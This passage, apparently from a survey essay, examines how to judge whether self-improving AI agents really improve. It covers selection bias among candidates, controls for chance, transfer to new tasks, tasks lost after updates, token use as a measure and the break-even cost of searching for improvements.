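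Notes can carry the effects of chance into later runs in the same way. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, had eleven models write lessons after the better of two tools had failed by chance. Models that read such a lesson named the worse tool for the next run 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for models that read an irrelevant note. The rate fell to 3.1% when the models writing lessons could record that nothing should change and got the same instruction after successes and failures.

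### Choosing the luckiest candidate

Noise is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, but keeping the highest-scoring candidate favours lucky ones and so biases the winning score upward. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If ten equally good candidates each attempt 40 tasks, with a 50% chance of passing each task, the winner's score will therefore be about 12 percentage points too high on average.

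Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for candidates that really do differ. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of their true gains and $e$ the standard deviation of the noise that varies from one candidate to the next. The best of $K$ candidates overstates its gain on average by

$$\kappa_K \, \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected highest value among $K$ standard draws, about 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. With $s = 0$ and $e = 8$, ten candidates give the 12 points above. If the candidates differ as much as the noise does, so that $s$ is also 8, the overstatement falls to about 9 points. The winner is then also about 9 points better than the average candidate, so half of its apparent lead is real.

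The problem is worse when most proposals are harmful. If an edit truly lowers the agent's score by 8 points, and the comparison with the old version has a standard error of 8 points, the edit will still come out ahead about one time in six. When it does, it will appear to raise the score by about 4 points on average.

Hu and Tang let small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, classifying bank customers' queries and solving arithmetic problems. A rewrite replaced the current instruction whenever it scored higher on a fixed set of selection tasks, and Hu and Tang measured accuracy separately on 600 held-out items. After the first rewrite, at most 39% of proposals improved on the current instruction, and in some settings only 4% did. The final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection tasks and by 1 to 5 points with 256.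 When a newer model started from an instruction that was already good, its scores on 16 selection tasks rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on the two classification problems, but its held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and didn't change on the other.

A fresh held-out test removes this bias, but only if nobody uses it to choose between versions. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 unused items, using about a tenth of the resources of a 16-task loop. This removed the overstatement on average, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

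Selection alone can't explain the largest gains in the field. The DGM gained 30 points on SWE-bench. Even if its 41 working agents had all been equally good and each had taken 60 tests, the top scorer would have looked only about 14 points better than it was.

### Spending more on each task

An agent that solves a task half the time will solve it in at least one of five attempts 97% of the time. If a test can pick out the successful attempt, the agent's score nearly doubles even though the individual attempts are no better than before. Longer reasoning can have a similar effect. The higher score may be worth paying for, but a developer could buy it without any self-improvement. A fair comparison gives the original agent the same budget to spend in the simplest way. AIDE² did this in part by fixing how much each research agent could spend.

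*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared harness evolution with parallel sampling on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The study tested three models and allowed each method five runs per task. Harness evolution used its runs to revise a shared harness, while parallel sampling kept the original harness and made five separate attempts. When neither method had access to the tests, harness evolution solved 67.4% of tasks, and parallel sampling, with the model choosing among its own answers, solved 72.3%. A single attempt with the original harness solved 68.2%.

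Harness evolution with access to the tests raised the single-attempt score only from 67.6% to 69.7%. When a task counted as solved if any of its five runs solved it, harness evolution scored 79.0%, while the original harness scored 82.0%. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the gains from evolving a harness "largely stem from making multiple attempts".

In the robot study's review of earlier research, Wang, Li and colleagues make a similar claim, that much apparent self-evolution is "lucky resampling". They credit this finding, apparently by mistake, to *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026). That paper's main experiments vary which model writes changes to a harness and which model uses them, but don't compare the changes with repeated sampling. Weak and strong models wrote about equally useful changes, with at most 3.1 points between the best and the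 worst on any benchmark. The Terminal-Bench experiment fits the description "lucky resampling" much better.

That experiment has limits too. The 82.0% depends on tests that pick out the right answer, which a user with a new bug usually doesn't have. Parallel sampling also requires five attempts at every future task, whereas an evolved harness needs only one, so the comparison could come out differently for an agent that does thousands of tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also found that in long games, where there was more room for improvement and more detailed feedback, adapting the harness to each task beat a search with the same budget by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on another set of games.

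The result of an equal-budget comparison can depend on how the control divides its budget. Wang, Li and colleagues compared one long session with the best of three sessions, each a third as long. On RoboLab, a set of 105 simulated robot tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better with three short sessions (48.5% against 46.9%), while Kimi K3 did much better with one long session (30.1% against 6.4%). Kimi typically needed 88 minutes to get its first success, but each short session lasted only 40, so restarting could not replace the longer session.

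### Trace Evolution Bench

Chance and selection can both affect the same experiment, so a convincing test needs several controls. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use four in *Trace Evolution Bench*. They fix the held-out tasks in advance and keep them out of every update. They accept an update only if the score on separate validation tasks doesn't fall, and otherwise restore the previous version. They also test an unchanged agent four times and call the difference between its highest and lowest scores the noise band. Finally, they subtract the unchanged agent's gain from the improving agent's gain in the same repetition. They count this difference, the paired excess, as improvement only if it is larger than that repetition's noise band.

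Each task in the main benchmark is to repair a bug in a single file, and hidden tests decide whether the repair works. There are 80 tasks for practice, 20 for validation and 40 held out. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent learns over three rounds by adding text to its prompt. One method, based on the prompt optimiser GEPA, rewrites a single instruction. The second uses an ACE playbook, and the third, based on the ExpeL system, collects insights from successes and failures. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The unchanged agent's scores are in percent, and all other figures are in points.

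| Repetition | Unchanged agent's four scores | Band | GEPA excess | ACE excess | ExpeL excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5, 67.5, 65.0, 60.0 | 7.5 | +15.0 | +20.0 | +15.0 |
| 2 | 62.5, 65.0, 62.5, 60.0 | 5.0 | +15.0 | +10.0 | +7.5 |
| 3 | 62.5, 62.5, 65.0, 52.5 | 12.5 | −12.5 | +10.0 | +20.0 |

The unchanged agent's score moved by 7.5, 5.0 and 12.5 points. Results on individual tasks can change a lot even when the total barely does. Between its last two tests in the first repetition, the agent failed 8 tasks that it had just solved and solved 6 that it had just failed, so its total fell by only two tasks.

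Seven of the nine results exceed their bands, far more than chance would normally produce. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the unchanged agent's score fell in all three repetitions. In the first, its decline was as large as the whole band, so any gain was enough to count. In the other two, a gain of two tasks was enough. The seven successful results have an average excess of 14.6 points, of which 5.7 come from the unchanged agent's decline. Subtracting that decline is correct if the hosted model really did get worse during the experiment, but if the decline was bad luck, it inflates the results of all three methods, since they share the same control.

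The pattern did not repeat with the other two models. GLM exceeded its band in two of eight comparable results, and MiniMax in one of seven. If the noise follows a bell curve and nothing has improved, roughly one result in seven should exceed its band, so three out of fifteen is close to what chance would produce. No method exceeded its band in every repetition with all three models.

Li and colleagues excluded three results in which the improving agent's first score differed by at least 10 points from that of the control, an unchanged agent. In one, GLM with ExpeL notes rose from 5% to 72.5%, an apparent gain of 67.5 points. But the control had started at 72.5%, so the method had only recovered from a bad first run.

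Comparison with the frozen control, an unchanged agent, made the biggest difference on a separate set of office tasks. DeepSeek's score rose by 17.5, 10.0 and 17.5 points with ExpeL notes, but the unchanged agent also gained 10.0, 7.5 and 15.0 points. No method exceeded its band with DeepSeek on these tasks. On a third set, questions about manufacturing data, no method exceeded its band in any comparable result with any model.

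These controls account less thoroughly for extra computing. The benchmark limits the tokens an agent uses on practice tasks, but doesn't count those used for validation or for the model calls that write the updates. The unchanged agent also doesn't get an equivalent amount of computing for extra attempts. The paired excess therefore can't show whether the notes were a better use of computing than retrying.

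### Choosing updates by validation score

A held-out test can show that the chosen update failed to help, but not whether the agent passed over a better one. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, studied this question using agents that learn rules for trading in a market. They froze each agent's notes or skills at six points along a sequence of tasks and tested them on held-out episodes. They compared the results with those of an agent that learned nothing, and with those of the same agent with its notes or skills switched off.

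Switching the skills off helps show where a gain came from. A method called SkillBoost scored 1.60 units above the unchanging agent on new tasks similar to those it had practised, and switching off its skills lowered its held-out scores by 1.24 on average. SkillOpt gained 0.76 on similar tasks, but switching off its skills hardly changed its held-out scores. Either something other than the skills produced SkillOpt's gain, or the skills helped on some held-out tasks and did about as much harm on others.

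Lin, Liu and colleagues found that agents often drafted updates with substantial held-out gains but consistently selected updates with smaller ones. The scores used for selection therefore predicted held-out results poorly, and the researchers identify evaluating candidates as the main bottleneck. The missed gain may be smaller than it appears. Even among ten equally good candidates, the one with the best held-out score will look better than it is, so part of the shortfall would appear even if there had been no better update to choose. Testing the apparent best candidate again on fresh episodes would show how much of its advantage was real.

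A stricter rule for accepting updates may screen out chance gains, but it can also reject useful updates. Hu and Tang tried a rule that replaced the old instruction only if the new one was better at the usual 5% level of statistical significance. On 16 tasks, an edit passes this test only if it fixes at least five and breaks none, or fixes more to offset any it breaks, and few useful edits do that. On the question-classification task, runs with this rule ended 7.4 and 12.3 points below runs that accepted any higher score, losing most of the available gain.

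Choosing an edit on half of the tasks and confirming it on the other half did no better than accepting any edit that scored higher, and neither did an acceptance rule calibrated on a pilot run. Using 256 selection tasks instead of 16 raised the held-out gain on question classification by 10.5 points for one model and 6.4 for another, but had no clear effect on arithmetic. The larger set also requires sixteen times as many task runs per candidate. With GEPA, using those runs to try more candidates worked about as well. Accepting any edit that scores higher and then measuring the final agent on fresh tasks may therefore be better than requiring confirmation of each edit.

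### Real gains that a small test misses

A gain inside the noise band may still be real. In Trace Evolution Bench, the ExpeL method exceeded its band in only six of its eight comparable results on coding, but its excess was positive in all eight and averaged 12.5 points. If ExpeL's notes had no effect, the chance of all eight being positive would be 1 in 256. Adjusting for the fact that ExpeL was picked afterwards as the best of three methods raises that chance to just over 1%, which is still fairly good evidence that the notes helped.

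Excluding unusual runs can also hide gains. With MiniMax, the GEPA method raised the score from 27.5% to 72.5% in one repetition. Li and colleagues excluded this result because the control had started 10 points higher, at 37.5%, but GEPA's final score was still 35 points above the control's starting score. The other two repetitions showed no comparable gain, so the result may be due to chance and should be rerun.

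A larger experiment can detect gains that no single comparison would establish. Wang, Li and colleagues combined 1,510 pairings of a model with a robot task, most of them with three runs without a library and three with one. They used two of the runs without a library as a baseline and the third as a control. On tasks that the model had never solved in the baseline runs, the control run had at least some success in 22.5% of cases, compared with 32.5% for runs with a library. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the whole 32.5% would have looked like the library's effect, but more than two thirds of it would have happened anyway, and the real benefit was the remaining 10 percentage points.

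How many tasks would settle a claim of a five-point gain? Suppose the old and new agents each attempt the same $n$ tasks once. Let $q$ be the share of tasks on which one succeeds and the other fails, and $\Delta$ the true gain. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the experiment needs about

$$n \approx 7.8 \times \frac{q-\Delta^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With $\Delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 310 tasks if the agents' results differ on a tenth of them and 620 if they differ on a fifth. Hu and Tang similarly estimate that detecting gains of a few points takes a few hundred items. Testing coding agents may take more. The results of DeepSeek's unchanged agent differed between runs on 14 of 40 tasks, or 35%, and at that rate the experiment needs about 1,100 tasks. With 40 tasks, it would detect a real five-point gain less than one time in ten, so a null result would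 give almost no evidence about gains this small.

Repeated runs can replace some of the tasks. Running both agents 25 times on the same 40 tasks could establish whether the new one is better at those 40, but a maintainer wants to know whether it is better at fixing bugs that nobody has reported yet, and finding that out requires a wider range of tasks. At the price per task in ELITE's comparison with the DGM, testing both agents once on 1,100 tasks would cost less than $140.

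## Whether gains transfer, last and repay their cost

Suppose the coding agent repairs more held-out bugs in date and time software than it used to, and comparison with a frozen control confirms that the gain is real. The maintainers of a payroll program might still hesitate to use the new version. What it learned about clock changes may not help with tax tables, and the update may have broken something the old version did well. Even if neither is a problem, the search for the new version may have cost more than it will save the maintainers.

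### Getting the right procedure to the right task

An agent's experience may fail to help with new tasks simply because its earlier tasks taught it nothing relevant. In *EvoAgentBench*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark that rules this out. They collected attempts by three models at tasks in web research, algorithm puzzles, software repair and office work. Another model compared the successes with the failures and wrote a card for each reusable procedure, stating when it applies and when it doesn't. Merging cards that described the same procedure left 170 "abilities". Each of the 267 test tasks shares at least one ability with a training task, but no task appears in both sets.

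They tested three automatic methods. Memento stores past cases and retrieves the most similar one, ReasoningBank retrieves strategies distilled from past attempts, and GEPA writes a single improved prompt for every task. For comparison, they gave agents skills written from the training cards and picked the skill for each test task by the abilities the benchmark had assigned to that task. The table shows the average change in score, in points, over the four kinds of task and two harnesses.

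| Model | Memento | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Skills picked by label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −2.4 | +3.6 | +1.2 | +7.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +1.5 | +2.4 | +3.5 | +10.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.7 | +0.4 | +5.7 | +5.8 |
| Combinations in which the score fell | 7 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 4 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The labelled skills helped in all 24 combinations of model, harness and kind of task. The training tasks therefore contained useful procedures, which worked even for models that were not used to produce them. None of the automatic methods was as dependable. In the worst failure, Memento cut a Qwen agent's success rate at software repair from 45.8% to 9.5%. That result alone made Memento's average effect with the smaller Qwen model negative, as the other seven combinations averaged a gain of 2.5 points. Gao and colleagues attribute such failures to retrieval, because tasks that look alike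 can need different solutions.

The paper calls the automatic methods "brittle", which is fair but a little harsh. Scores rose in 54 of the 72 combinations, and several of the declines were about a point, well inside the margin of error. The labelled skills also set an unrealistic standard. The benchmark assigned abilities to each test task by examining attempts at that task alongside its correct answer, so the label hints to the agent what kind of solution works. A user with a new bug has no such label, and better retrieval might recover only part of the gap.

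Retrieval isn't always necessary, either. On software repair, GEPA's single prompt raised Gemma's scores in the two harnesses by 17.3 and 20.2 points, from only 25.0% and 17.3%. These gains were about twice those from the labelled skills. When an agent fails for the same reason on most tasks, one general instruction may help more than a library of skills.

### When a sensible rule meets the wrong task

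*RecurSciBench* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between scientific problems. Four self-improving systems learned from tasks in physics, chemistry, life sciences, and earth and space sciences. Each system went through this process six times, with different sets of source tasks, which produced 24 improved versions. Xu and colleagues then froze each version and compared it with the original system on 20 new tasks, each of which involved building a predictive model of a dataset.

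They score a result by comparing its error $e$ with the error $e_{\text{ref}}$ of a reference solution:

$$q = \frac{e_{\text{ref}}}{e_{\text{ref}} + e}$$

A result as good as the reference scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The 24 average changes ranged from −3.34% to +2.62%, and half were negative. Near the reference level, these extremes correspond to an error about 7% larger or 5% smaller.

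Both are too small to establish much. Judging by the standard errors that Xu and colleagues publish, none of the 24 overall changes exceeds two standard errors. EvoScientist improved in all six of its versions and SIA-H declined in all six, but this may not reflect a real difference between the systems, because each set of six is compared with a single measurement of the original agent. SIA-H's original had the highest overall score of any version of any system, so if that score was high by chance, all six successors would seem to have declined.

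The results in individual fields are more informative because the logs show what went wrong. In life sciences, the score of one version of HyperAgents fell from 0.499 to 0.484, with standard errors of about 0.003. This version had stored a rule to submit the simplest model when several did about equally well in validation. One new task was to predict carbon dioxide flux for every half-hour of 2018, given that year's weather and three earlier years of data. With only three years to validate on, the candidates were hard to tell apart, so the rule applied. In two of the three runs, the agent submitted the historical average for the month and time of day, which ignores the weather. In the third, it mixed that average with a weather model. All three runs did worse than every run of the original agent.

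EvoScientist learned a more helpful rule from chemistry tasks, that validation should imitate the final test. Its chemistry score didn't change, but its physics score rose from 0.505 to 0.541, mainly because of two tasks that required predictions beyond the observed range. On the one about how a laminate responds to force, all three runs beat every run of the original.

Both rules are generally good advice, but the first needed a condition, such as "unless the simple model leaves out information the question depends on". The agent had not learned from the source tasks to add this condition.

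### Preventing overfitting to the selection tasks

A search that uses the same selection tasks in every round tends to accumulate rules that suit those tasks. *RRSI* (2026), short for regularized recursive self-improvement, aims to prevent this when an agent evolves its harness. In statistics, regularisation means constraining a model so that it fits the general pattern in its data rather than random quirks. RRSI constrains how changes are proposed and selected, but leaves all the usual parts of the harness open to editing. For the coding agent, such constraints might require an edit to address a fault seen in several repositories, or require a larger gain from a more complicated edit.

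The method is meant to filter out three kinds of false progress: changes fitted to one benchmark, lucky scores and needless complexity. In tests on coding, office tasks and engineering design, the resulting harnesses improved performance on held-out tasks and on other benchmarks. They also used less computing per task than harnesses evolved without the constraints, as expected if unconstrained evolution adds needless complexity. The model's weights stayed fixed, and *RRSI* leaves open whether the approach works for very different agents or much longer runs. ELITE selected changes without task scores, so its lead on benchmarks outside the search offers some independent support for the diagnosis.

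Without such precautions, results on other benchmarks are mixed. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four methods of harness evolution for 20 rounds each, using GPT-5.4. They started from two harnesses, MiniSWE and Codex, and used two benchmarks: τ³-Banking, in which the agent serves bank customers, and Terminal-Bench 2, which consists of command-line tasks. They compared the 16 evolved agents with the originals over eight attempts at every task.

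Ten of the 16 evolved agents were more reliable than the original on held-out tasks from the same benchmark, meaning they succeeded in a higher share of attempts. Only seven were more reliable on a different benchmark of the same general kind. An agent can also become able to solve more tasks without becoming more reliable overall. One Codex agent that had evolved on Terminal-Bench 2 solved 85.0% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software benchmark, at least once in eight attempts, up from 77.0%, while its average success rate went from 45.1% to 45.0%.

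### Abilities lost in an update

All 16 evolved agents solved tasks that the original had not, but each also failed to solve at least one task that the original had. A task counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. The table shows four of the evolved agents, all built on MiniSWE.

| Evolved agent | Solved by the original | Lost | Gained | Solved after evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
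| A-Evolve, Terminal-Bench 2 | 77 of 89 | 2 | 2 | 77 |
| A-Evolve, τ³-Banking | 53 of 97 | 6 | 7 | 54 |
| HyperAgents, τ³-Banking | 53 of 97 | 10 | 13 | 56 |
| AHE, τ³-Banking | 53 of 97 | 4 | 15 | 64 |

In the first row, the agent lost two tasks and gained two others, so the total didn't change. In the second, 13 changes produced a net gain of one task. The HyperAgents version raised its average success rate by 5.2 points but lost ten tasks, and a bank that depended on one of them would have good reason to keep the old agent.

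Some of these losses would have happened without any update. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt will solve it at least once in eight attempts 57% of the time. Two identical agents would therefore disagree on the task about half the time, and each disagreement would count as a gain or a loss. A control agent that is never updated would show how much of the turnover is chance. On the banking tasks, Wang and colleagues found that some overall results changed direction between the first four runs and the last four.

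The records show specific faults behind some of the largest declines. A Codex agent evolved with GEPA fell from six successes in eight attempts to one on an image-rendering task, because its program now relied on a file that didn't exist in the test environment. Another Codex agent, evolved with AHE, fell from five successes to none on a banking request. It opened a checking account and stopped, although the customer had also asked for a savings account.

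Useful changes can also interfere with each other. For the HyperAgents version on banking tasks, Wang and colleagues added two groups of changes to the original separately and then together. One group raised the success rate from 27.4% to 34.4%, the other raised it to 32.0%, and the two together raised it to 32.6%. The groups may partly fix the same tasks, which would explain why their benefits don't add up, but not why the pair scored below the better group alone. That 1.8-point difference could be noise.

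One remedy is to reject any update that causes many losses. Wang and colleagues tried a rule that required a higher average and allowed a mean loss per task of at most 5 percentage points. Given four versions from each search, the rule kept the best one in 6 of 16 cases, compared with 15 under the methods' own rules. The comparison favors those rules because three of the four methods accept every version that completes its evaluation. But the stricter rule is also unreliable, because it judged losses from only two attempts at each task. On a task that an agent solves half the time, two identical agents with two attempts each will show an apparent loss of 19 points on average, so the rule can easily reject a version because of bad luck.

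Wang and colleagues' own method, AGE, took a milder approach and did better. It modifies A-Evolve to use lost tasks only to break ties between equally good parents, and it lets an update with an equal score replace its parent if the update is cheaper to run. It also changes how the system diagnoses failures and writes edits. Across the four combinations of harness and benchmark, AGE's agents lost 10 tasks in total, compared with 19 for A-Evolve's, and were more reliable in every combination. However, there was only one run per combination, and the researchers designed the changes after studying results on the same two benchmarks, so AGE still needs testing on tasks that did not influence its design.

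### Falling token use as a sign of learning

In *SEA-Eval*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) count the tokens, or units of text, that an agent reads and writes over a series of similar tasks. They argue that if the agent is turning experience into reusable procedures, its token use should fall while its success rate holds up. A benchmark that reports only success rates would not show this drop.

In the main experiment, five agents did the same easy task three times in a row and then two variants of it, such as the same search on a different website. Codex ran on GPT-5.5 and the other four ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives average token counts in thousands.

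| Agent | First run | Second run | Third run | First variant | Second variant | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 199 | 79 | 64 | 96 | 140 | 95.0% |
| OpenClaw | 1,905 | 1,059 | 1,119 | 869 | 898 | 96.7% |
| Hermes | 356 | 271 | 227 | 234 | 299 | 65.0% |
| Claude Code | 252 | 94 | 100 | 172 | 105 | 91.7% |
| Codex | 129 | 116 | 115 | 107 | 158 | 85.0% |

GenericAgent used 68% fewer tokens on its third run of a task than on its first. An agent can save tokens on an identical task just by remembering the answer, so the results on variants of the task matter more. On the variants, GenericAgent still used 52% and 30% fewer tokens than at the start.

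Jiang and colleagues contrast this with OpenClaw, which they accuse of "pseudo-evolution" because its token use barely changed. That is true of the median change across tasks, but OpenClaw's average fell by 41% over the three runs, and on the variants it was 54% and 53% below the first run, larger reductions than GenericAgent's. Presumably a few tasks that had used many tokens came to use far fewer, while most stayed the same. Whether OpenClaw seems to have learned anything therefore depends on whether the mean or the median is used. The set has only 12 easy tasks, so one or two of them can change the result.

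Token counts can also fall for reasons unrelated to learning. Hermes, Claude Code and Codex had a limit of 15 minutes per task, after which a run used no more tokens. The other two didn't have this limit. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that caching of repeated text makes the figures for Claude Code and Codex hard to interpret. Codex also used so few tokens at the start that it had little room to reduce its use.

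The larger problem is that learning can make an agent more expensive. EvoScientist wrote a program to check its own numbers in 2 of 60 test runs before its analysis tasks and in 38 of 60 after them. In one run, the check exposed a bug, and the repaired answer beat every answer from the original agent. EvoScientist's input per task also rose by about 15%. In EvoAgentBench, GEPA raised Gemma's average score in the OpenClaw harness by about 5 points but increased the number of turns by 45%. In Wang and colleagues' study, 8 of the 11 agents that became more reliable also cost more per attempt. Judging learning by falling cost would count all of these gains as failures. Token use is a good measure of progress on routine tasks that an agent already completes, but it is misleading for tasks on which the agent used to give up too early or skip a check.

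An agent that costs more per attempt can still save money if it needs fewer attempts. On the banking tasks, the AHE agent cost $0.89 per attempt and the original cost $0.78. But with four attempts per task, the AHE agent solved 56.7% of tasks at least once, for about $3.56 a task. The original solved 54.6% at least once with eight attempts, for about $6.23 a task.

### When an improvement pays for itself

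These running costs exclude the cost of finding the improvement. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) call the tokens an agent spends on improving itself the "RSI tax", and they argue that any comparison should add it to the tokens spent on tasks. They divide the tax into exploration, writing and verification, and verification made up 74.8% to 93.6% of it in the three methods they studied. Even if exploration and writing used no tokens, the tax would fall by about a quarter at most, while halving the tokens spent on verification would cut it by 37% to 47%. This fits the results for ELITE, whose search avoided task scores and was far cheaper than the DGM's.

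Zhang and colleagues also found that a substantial share of the tax went to versions or stored items that the agent never used later. Some of this may be unavoidable, since a search has to try bad ideas to find good ones, but storing a skill that passes its tests and is never used is more clearly wasteful.

The simplest way to judge whether the tax was worth paying is to calculate how many tasks the new agent must do before its savings cover it. If the improvement cost $C$, and the cost of an attempt fell from $c_0$ to $c_1$, the break-even number is

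$$N^* = \frac{C}{c_0 - c_1}$$

Wang and colleagues' figures supply a case. Evolving the MiniSWE harness with AHE on Terminal-Bench 2 cost $853.40 and lowered the cost of an attempt from $0.774 to $0.639. The saving is $0.135, so

$$N^* = \frac{853.40}{0.774 - 0.639} \approx 6{,}300$$

A team that runs the agent 100 times a day would recover the cost of the search in about nine weeks. At 10 runs a day, it would take 21 months, by which time the team would probably have changed models. A general fall in model prices doesn't shorten these periods, because it reduces the cost of the search and the saving per run in the same proportion.

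The calculation understates the new agent's benefit because it doesn't count the rise in success rate from 65.9% to 70.2%. The cost per successful attempt fell from about $1.17 to $0.91, and on that basis the improvement pays for itself after roughly 4,600 attempts. But the calculation also leaves out engineers' time, and the saving may be smaller on a team's own tasks, because 69 of the 89 tasks used to measure it had also guided or tested changes during the evolution.

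When the new agent costs more to run, the simple formula gives no break-even point, and one has to put a value on success. If a solved task is worth $v$, and the success rate rises from $p_0$ to $p_1$, then

$$N^* = \frac{C}{v(p_1 - p_0) - (c_1 - c_0)}$$

Evolving the AHE agent for banking cost $1,235. This raised its success rate by 5.4 percentage points and its running cost by $0.112 per attempt. If each success is worth $10, the agent breaks even after about 2,900 attempts. If each is worth $2, it never breaks even, because the extra successes don't cover the extra running cost.

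### Why the findings conflict

The disappointing results on scientific tasks are hard to reconcile with those for AIDE², which Srikanth and colleagues found improved even on a weather-modelling task unlike any of its selection tasks. One reason may be that AIDE²'s selection tasks and outside benchmarks all involve repeatedly editing code to raise a score, so better search habits help with all of them. Success in RecurSciBench often depended on choosing the right kind of model for a particular dataset, and a general habit could lead an agent to choose the wrong one.

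The agents also had different amounts of room to improve. AIDE² started from a pared-down agent with obvious faults. Wang and colleagues' study applied the same four methods, with the same model, to MiniSWE and Codex. Seven of the eight agents built on MiniSWE became more reliable on the benchmark they evolved on, compared with only four of the eight built on Codex, which had started with higher scores. However, the methods could edit MiniSWE's source code but only the outer layers of Codex, so the freedom to make deeper changes may explain the difference just as well.

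Models differ in how well they use experience, but they don't fall into a simple order. In EvoAgentBench, Memento helped the larger Qwen model on average and hurt the smaller one, while GEPA helped Gemma most. RecurSciBench ran every system on GLM-5.3-Flash, and Xu and colleagues say the effect of this choice is untested.

The experiments differed more in search budget than in the models they used. In RecurSciBench, HyperAgents produced four new candidates from each set of source tasks. Its original run on paper review and robot rewards lasted about 100 rounds, as did the main run of AIDE². A search that tries four candidates may never find a change worth transferring. A longer search is more likely to find one, but also to overfit.

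RecurSciBench would be a good test of which effect is stronger, because it already separates source tasks from test tasks. Researchers could run HyperAgents there for 4, 20 and 100 rounds with a cheap model and a strong one, and retest the original agent alongside each new version. If the smaller budget explains the poor results, scores on the test tasks should rise with the number of rounds. If overfitting explains them, scores on the source tasks should keep rising after scores on the test tasks have stopped.
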